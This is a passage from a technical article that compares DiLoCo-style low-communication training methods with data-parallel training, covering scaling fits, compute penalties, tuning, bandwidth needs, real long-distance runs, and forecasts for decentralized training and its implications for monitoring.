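Charles and colleagues fitted a power law to the losses in the sweep for each method, $L(N)\approx A N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. DiLoCo's curves start higher and fall faster, so each should eventually cross the data-parallel curve. Setting the two laws equal gives the model size at the crossing:

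$$N^{*}=\left(\frac{A_{\text{DiLoCo}}}{A_{\text{DP}}}\right)^{1/(\alpha_{\text{DP}}-\alpha_{\text{DiLoCo}})}.$$

| Method | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Crossing, in parameters | Range from rounding of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 18.129 | −0.0953 | | |
| DiLoCo, $M=2$ | 18.768 | −0.0969 | 2.5 billion | 0.7 to 11 billion |
| DiLoCo, $M=4$ | 19.762 | −0.0992 | 4 billion | 2.3 to 7.2 billion |
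| DiLoCo, $M=8$ | 21.051 | −0.1018 | 10 billion | 7 to 14 billion |

The crossing points are calculated from the published fits. Their ranges are wide because the curves are nearly parallel, so changing an exponent in the fourth decimal place moves the crossing point by billions of parameters.

The measurements agree with the prediction for 2 replicas but not with the one for 4. With 4 replicas at 10 billion parameters, the fits predicted that DiLoCo's loss would be 0.35% below that of data-parallel training, but it was 0.29% above. The team did not train a model larger than 2.4 billion parameters with 8 replicas, so the predicted point at which DiLoCo's loss falls below that of data-parallel training remains untested for 8 replicas.

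The curves are also too imprecise for this purpose. They predict a data-parallel loss of 2.02 at 10 billion parameters, but the actual loss was 2.09. That error of about 3% is ten times as large as the gaps in question. One likely reason is that a pure power law falls toward zero, while no model can predict text perfectly. When Thérien and colleagues added a constant for the loss that no model can eliminate, the average error of their predictions at 3.1 billion parameters fell from about 5.6% to 1.1%.

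### The penalty in compute

Even a 1% higher loss matters, because reducing the loss by 1% takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the results of Charles and colleagues to estimate that going from 1 to 8 replicas is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.5. It also estimates that, "naively", 10,000 replicas would need 6 times the compute of centralized training. Both figures follow from a penalty that grows with the number of replicas $M$ as $M^{0.195}$.

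Epoch AI doesn't show its calculation, but the joint law that Charles and colleagues fitted to all replica counts gives similar numbers:

$$L(N,M)\approx 19.226\,N^{-0.0985}M^{0.0116}.$$

To cancel the factor $M^{0.0116}$, the model has to grow by a factor of $M^{0.0116/0.0985}=M^{0.118}$. At 20 tokens per parameter, the data grow in proportion to the model, so compute grows with the square of model size, or by a factor of about $M^{0.236}$. That is 1.6 times the compute for 8 replicas and 8.8 times for 10,000.

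The joint law assigns a given number of replicas the same penalty at every model size, which is a serious weakness. It predicts that loss with 8 replicas will be 2.4% higher than with one, but in the sweep the difference fell from 4.0% at 35 million parameters to 1.5% at 2.4 billion. According to the single-replica power law, making up that difference would take about 2.3 times the compute at the smaller size and 1.4 times at the larger. A factor of 1.5 is therefore probably too high for large models with 8 replicas.

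The joint law may underestimate the loss when there are many replicas. Horoi and colleagues trained their 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas. The law predicts a loss 5.8% above that of a single replica, but they measured 16.9%. Part of the difference may come from batch size. Horoi and colleagues fixed the total batch at 524,000 tokens, which leaves each of 128 replicas with two sequences per step, whereas Charles and colleagues chose the best batch size for each replica count.

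Increasing the total batch would help only up to a point. In the joint fit, the best total batch grows as $M^{0.34}$, so each replica's share shrinks as $M^{-0.66}$. With 10,000 replicas, each would process a batch about 440 times smaller than the best batch for a single replica. Neither study tested anything close to this, so the sixfold estimate is only a rough guess.

### Tuning rules

DiLoCo adds settings that would take a lot of compute to tune on a large model. Charles and colleagues found that the most important of them, the outer learning rate, hardly depends on model size. The best value for a given number of replicas was the same at all model sizes from 335 million parameters up, so a team can find it on a small model and reuse it on a larger one.

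The best outer learning rate rises with the number of replicas and with $H$. The original value of 0.7, for 8 replicas and $H=500$, and Streaming DiLoCo's 0.4, for 2 replicas and $H=100$, fit this pattern. The rise with $H$ surprised the team, since replicas drift further apart over longer intervals, which might seem to require a lower rate.

Agarwala's theory accounts for the rise with replica count. In the linear model with a fixed total batch $B$, the noise is a sum of terms with coefficients

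$$\frac{M^{s-1}}{B^{s}}\,\nu^{2}\eta^{2s},\qquad s=1,\dots,H,$$

where $\eta$ is here the inner learning rate and $\nu$ the outer one. The first term does not depend on $M$, but all later terms grow with it, so splitting a batch among more replicas adds noise. Dividing the inner rate by $\sqrt{M}$ and multiplying the outer rate by $\sqrt{M}$ roughly cancels the increase. The measurements agree with only half of this advice. In the joint fit of Charles and colleagues, the best inner learning rate also rises, as $M^{0.29}$. Their total batch grew with $M$ and they used AdamW, so the theory may not carry over.

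DiLoCo works best with larger batches than data-parallel training. According to the separate fits for a 2.4-billion-parameter model, DiLoCo's best total batch is about 1.7 times the data-parallel one when it uses 1 replica, 2.4 times with 2 and 3.5 times with 8. With the number of tokens fixed, a larger batch means fewer steps, so a team with enough chips can finish sooner even if its links are fast. Loss rises quickly in data-parallel training when the batch exceeds its best size, but changes much less in DiLoCo.

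The team tested synchronization intervals ($H$) from 1 to 300, using the best inner learning rates and batch sizes from the main sweep. $H=1$ gave the highest loss. Above that, loss rose with $H$, but less steeply in larger models, so they can synchronize less often for the same drop in quality.

The team reused these settings without further tuning in longer training runs of up to 320 tokens per parameter, with 1, 2 and 4 replicas. The differences between methods stayed small compared with the effects of model size and training length.

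### Changing the inner optimizer

Making the replicas' updates more similar before averaging them can reduce the replica penalty. MuLoCo replaces AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer. The update to a weight matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength. Muon makes these values roughly equal, so that a few directions don't dominate. It also stores one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two.

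In a 416-million-parameter model, Thérien and colleagues compared the outer gradients of 2 to 16 replicas with that of a single replica. Muon's outer gradients were better aligned with the single-replica gradient than AdamW's, and averaging shrank their singular values less. With more than 2 replicas, MuLoCo (DiLoCo with Muon as the inner optimizer) also lost less quality relative to data-parallel Muon than DiLoCo did relative to data-parallel AdamW. This advantage persisted in models of up to 3.1 billion parameters.

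It did not hold at 15 billion parameters. The team trained six models of that size on 305 billion tokens each, using settings extrapolated from the smaller models.

| Method | Batch, million tokens | Evaluation loss | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, AdamW | 2.1 | 1.887 | 66.2% |
| Data-parallel, Muon | 4.2 | 1.864 | 66.8% |
| DiLoCo, $M=1$ | 1.0 | 1.891 | 66.9% |
| MuLoCo, $M=1$ | 16.8 | 1.884 | 67.0% |
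| DiLoCo, $M=16$ | 4.2 | 1.906 | 65.7% |
| MuLoCo, $M=16$ | 8.4 | 1.917 | 65.9% |

With 16 replicas, MuLoCo's loss was 2.8% above that of data-parallel Muon, while DiLoCo's was 1.0% above that of data-parallel AdamW. But MuLoCo's main benefit at this size was a shorter run, since it used twice DiLoCo's batch and took half as many steps.

### Changing the averaging

Horoi and colleagues instead changed how DiLoCo combines the replicas' updates. They tested five methods from model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models into one, and built IsoLoCo from the best. IsoLoCo averages the outer gradients as DiLoCo does, replaces the singular values of each averaged matrix with their mean, and then takes the Nesterov step. Most of the improvement comes from reducing the largest singular values. In the 178-million-parameter model with 8 replicas, reducing only those values gave a loss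 of 2.894, compared with 2.889 for full IsoLoCo and 2.950 for DiLoCo.

The table shows the change in loss relative to data-parallel AdamW, with $H=30$.

| Replicas | DiLoCo, 178 million | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4% | −1.4% | −0.1% | −1.7% |
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 16 | +4.3% | +1.7% | +2.8% | −0.2% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +3.2% |
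| 128 | +16.5% | +9.7% | not run | not run |

At 512 million parameters, IsoLoCo with up to 16 replicas beats data-parallel training. Some of the gain comes from a better outer optimizer, since IsoLoCo is still 1.5% worse with 16 replicas than with one.

IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo shrinks when the replicas synchronize less often. With 8 replicas and 178 million parameters, it falls from 2.1% at $H=30$ to 0.6% at $H=240$. It is also smaller in the largest model tested, which has 1 billion parameters, at 1.2% with 8 replicas and $H=30$. Using Muon inside IsoLoCo lowers the loss further when there are many replicas, by another 0.9% at 128.

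### Changing the interval during training

In *AutoLoCo*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust the interval $H$ as training proceeds. After each round, their method checks how far the replicas moved and how much of that movement remained after averaging. If both look normal for the current run, it tries a longer interval. When the interval is longer than its starting value, the method also lowers the outer momentum and raises the outer learning rate.

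In 50,000-step training runs of a 215-million-parameter model with 8 replicas, AutoLoCo synchronized 73 times and reached a validation loss of 2.784. DiLoCo at $H=500$ synchronized 100 times and reached 2.802. Data-parallel training reached 2.723, so AutoLoCo closed less than a quarter of the gap between DiLoCo and data-parallel training.

In a test with 4 replicas, adaptive intervals alone raised the training loss slightly, from 2.825 to 2.831. The loss fell to 2.812 only after the team also adjusted the outer momentum and learning rate. This fits the earlier finding that longer intervals need a higher outer learning rate. The test does not show whether better outer settings would have helped ordinary DiLoCo as much.

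AutoLoCo came closer to data-parallel training when fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on conversations. With 8 replicas, it reached a test loss of 0.877 after 49 synchronizations. DiLoCo reached 0.911 after 65, and data-parallel training reached 0.875. On HumanEval+, a programming test, AutoLoCo scored 22.6%, DiLoCo 15.2% and data-parallel training 25.6%.

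## Whether the savings hold for the largest training runs

The quality comparisons so far use models with at most 15 billion parameters, far fewer than many leading models have. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that DiLoCo would need for models with 405 and 671 billion parameters, but they trained no model larger than 10 billion.

### Simulated bandwidth for very large models

The Streaming DiLoCo paper simulates training for two published designs, Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. It estimates that a training step takes 26 seconds for Llama 3 and 20 seconds for DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the simulated link speed, in Gbit/s, that plain DiLoCo needs to keep the chips computing 50% or 95% of the time.

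| Method | 405 billion, 50% | 405 billion, 95% | 671 billion, 50% | 671 billion, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 126.5 | 323.8 | 323.8 | 686.6 |
| DiLoCo, $H=10$ | 19.3 | 184.2 | 49.4 | 390.7 |
| DiLoCo, $H=50$ | 3.6 | 59.6 | 7.5 | 126.5 |
| DiLoCo, $H=100$ | 2.0 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 72.0 |
| DiLoCo, $H=300$ | 0.7 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 28.1 |

With $H=100$, the replicas exchange 100 times less data, but at 95% utilization the required link speed falls only about tenfold for both models. As with smaller models, this is because plain DiLoCo, unlike data-parallel training, has to pause while it exchanges data. To reach 95% utilization, the pause can last at most 5/95 of the computing time, or about 5.3 steps for every 100 steps of computing. At 50% utilization the pause can last as long as the 100 steps, and the saving for Llama 3 rises to about 63-fold.

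To reach 95% utilization, DeepSeek-V3 needs about twice the link speed that Llama 3 does with every method, because it has 1.7 times as many parameters to exchange and its steps are shorter. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it does less computing for each parameter it sends.

Streaming DiLoCo's changes should help at these sizes too. If the 405-billion-parameter replicas sent 4-bit fragments continuously with $H=100$, each would send 1,620 gigabits per 2,600 seconds of computing, an average of 0.6 Gbit/s. Replicas of the 671-billion-parameter model would average 1.3 Gbit/s. These are calculated averages, and combining data from many sites could double them.

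### Runs over real long-distance links

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens over the internet. It set $H=100$ and sent outer gradients in 8 bits. According to Epoch AI, the contributing machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, so synchronization took about a sixth of the time. An 8-bit copy of the model is 80 gigabits, and sending it once in 7 minutes requires an average of 0.19 Gbit/s.

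INTELLECT-1's quality is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates from the developers' test results that the model would score about 98 on Epoch's index of general capability. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a coding model from about the same time, has a similar score and used a similar amount of compute. This suggests DiLoCo did no drastic harm, but the models differ in size and purpose, so the comparison is too rough to show a gap of a few percent.

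Google compared the speed of its 12-billion-parameter run with a matched baseline. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that 8 replicas spread across four US regions trained about as fast as 8 replicas in a single data center, because each exchange finished within one training step. Data-parallel training across the same regions was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

Douillard gives the link speed as 2 to 5 Gbit/s. At that speed, a full set of 16-bit gradients for 12 billion parameters takes 38 to 96 seconds to send, which explains why data-parallel training was so slow. But the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large data-parallel run would reserve much more bandwidth. The run shows that Decoupled DiLoCo can use modest links, and its results are about speed, not model quality.

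In December 2025, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model in a run called Covenant-72B. It used SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo that synchronizes infrequently, uses low-precision numbers, and sends only part of each outer gradient. Methods that leave values out often store them and add them to later exchanges, so the information is delayed rather than lost.

The better evidence on quality comes from smaller models. The Decoupled DiLoCo team trained dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on 26, 72 and 141 billion tokens respectively, using either their method with 8 replicas or data-parallel training, and found similar test scores at each size. The team also trained the 2-billion-parameter model for longer.

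| Tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, data-parallel | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Decoupled DiLoCo starts slightly behind and ends slightly ahead. The differences are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that long training makes the method worse.

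Mixture-of-experts models were a less certain case because they need to spread tokens evenly among their experts, and each replica can balance only its own tokens. A model with 2.8 billion parameters active per token, trained on 170 billion tokens, averaged 68.4 on text and 54.9 on images with data-parallel training, compared with 67.9 and 55.1 with Decoupled DiLoCo using 8 replicas.

### Whether large developers need it

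Decoupled DiLoCo argues that the method becomes more attractive as training runs grow, because larger clusters fail more often, which makes keeping all chips in step less efficient, and because the quality gap to data-parallel training shrinks. The evidence that the gap shrinks is mixed, since the 4-replica gap in experiments by Charles and colleagues stopped shrinking between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters.

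Recent figures from Meta help test the argument about failures. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes a cluster in Ohio that already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings. Meta plans to expand it to about a million, "all functioning in lockstep". While training its Muse Wonder models there, Meta had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, and it has since improved the rate to one per more than 54,000. Goodput in pre-training was above 85%.

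The Decoupled DiLoCo simulations assume one interruption per chip per year, or one every 8,760 chip-hours, which is about six times Meta's latest rate. At Meta's rate, a million GPUs would have an interruption roughly every three minutes, about as often as 160,000 simulated chips. This conversion is rough, because the two companies use different hardware and may count interruptions differently. In the simulation of 150,000 chips, Decoupled DiLoCo got about 11% more useful training done than elastic data-parallel training, compared with 52% more at 1.2 million chips.

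Meta's goodput also limits how much any fault-tolerant method could help. Starting from 85%, a method that lost no time would increase useful training time by about 18%. A modest loss of training efficiency from splitting the run could cancel much of that gain.

Large developers can also solve the bandwidth problem by buying more bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical run that uses ordinary data-parallel training across 23 US sites, which together use 10 gigawatts of power and are joined by 4,800 km of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. To finish in 100 days, each step must take less than about 4.8 seconds.

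Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, which lengthens training by at most 5%. Signals take only 24 milliseconds of that to travel the length of the network, but sending the gradients in the remaining time requires 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and the server racks another $150 billion. Saving on the network is therefore hardly a reason to accept a worse training method. If DiLoCo needed 1% more compute to reach the same quality, the extra servers would cost $1.5 billion, more than three times the price of the whole network.

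Actual spending on fiber may be higher. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. That would still be only about 4% of the cost of Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster, and a company can use such a network for more than one training run.

A stronger argument for DiLoCo is that bandwidth on this scale may not be available in time. The reference page *multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that the company's network between AI data centers has a capacity of up to 400,000 Gbit/s. Epoch AI's plan needs 15 times as much on each link. With $H=100$ and the same 5% allowance, plain DiLoCo would have 24 seconds for each exchange and need about 48,000 Gbit/s. By this calculation, links with the capacity Microsoft already advertises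 could handle the run.

Developers have nevertheless trained across several sites while still synchronizing frequently. Google trained the first Gemini models on groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers, using synchronous data-parallel training between the groups. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, and large training jobs are synchronous, according to a paper it contributed to. Nvidia tested data-parallel training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

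Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power. Using several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and it adds network links that can fail. A single campus can also run any future training method that needs heavy communication. For clusters above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to link several sites, because utilities struggle to supply that much power in one place.

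Decoupled DiLoCo appeals to Google partly because it can use chips that would otherwise sit idle, including older ones in other regions. Douillard's announcement describes the method as practical for "production-level" training. But it also calls tightly synchronized training highly effective for today's leading models, and presents the new method as one of several approaches Google is exploring for future models.

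### Thousands of small contributors

Training over the public internet is much harder than linking a few large sites. Epoch AI takes 60 Mbit/s as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, data-parallel training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years. Synchronizing 500 times less often would cut this to 10 years, and also sending 4 bits per number instead of 32 would reduce it to about 15 months.

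Memory is another obstacle. Every DiLoCo replica holds the whole model, and storing just the parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model as 16-bit numbers takes 810 gigabytes. Home computers could contribute only if several shared one replica. Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model by dividing it among machines, which have to exchange intermediate results during every training step. The company compresses these results up to 100-fold.

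Despite these difficulties, Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet at frontier scale is probably technically feasible. Its argument starts from INTELLECT-1, whose exchanges would be eight times smaller if they used 4 bits per value instead of 8 and included only a quarter of the values. A model eight times as large could then be trained with exchanges of the original size. Since larger models also need more data, such a run would use about 64 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

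Overlapping communication with training would allow further growth. Suppose the model grows by a factor $n$. Epoch AI assumes that the total computing power of the cluster grows by $n^2$ and the batch size by $n^{0.3}$, so the computing time between exchanges changes by $n\cdot n^{0.3}/n^2=n^{-0.7}$. The exchange itself takes $n$ times as long. Starting from 38 minutes of training and 7 of synchronization, the exchange still fits behind the computing as long as

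$$7n\le 38\,n^{-0.7},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\le\left(\frac{38}{7}\right)^{1/1.7}\approx 2.7 .$$

Epoch AI rounds this down to a model twice as large, trained with four times the compute. Together, the two improvements allow about 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute. That is still only about a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from xAI. Matching Grok 4's compute would therefore also take faster links, longer intervals between synchronizations or stronger compression, and developers have yet to test many of these techniques together at scale.

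Epoch AI assumes that developers add chips so quickly that larger models have less time for each exchange, whereas in the DiLoCo simulations they have more. If Epoch AI is right, bandwidth needs rise faster with model size than in the simulations.

The number of replicas matters even more. A company with a few large sites can run one replica at each and lose little quality, but the loss for a network of thousands of contributors could be large and remains untested.

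Epoch AI is more doubtful that internet projects can gather enough chips. By December 2025, the largest such runs had used between $6\times10^{22}$ and $6\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, which Epoch AI estimated was about 1,000 times less than frontier runs used. INTELLECT-1 was at the bottom of this range and used roughly 8,000 times less compute than Grok 4. At 20 tokens per parameter, Covenant-72B would need about $6\times10^{23}$ operations, which is still at the top of the December 2025 range.

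Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap between them would shrink fourfold each year, to about 250 times by December 2026, and close after about five and a half years. This projection doesn't account for runs since Epoch AI's analysis.

Epoch AI estimated how far such growth could go by looking at other networks that pool computers. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home had enough computing power for a training run of about $2\times10^{25}$ operations in 100 days, 1/25 of the operations used to train Grok 4. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could support a run of $3\times10^{27}$ operations. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

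This forecast matters for regulation, because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large, visible data centers. That assumption still holds if developers link several of them, since each site remains easy to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites in September 2026. Training across thousands of small sites would be much harder to track. Epoch AI expects such projects to trail the frontier, but perhaps not by much, as chips and training methods become more efficient. Rules enforced through large data centers would then miss models below a certain scale, and that scale would rise as training over the internet improves.
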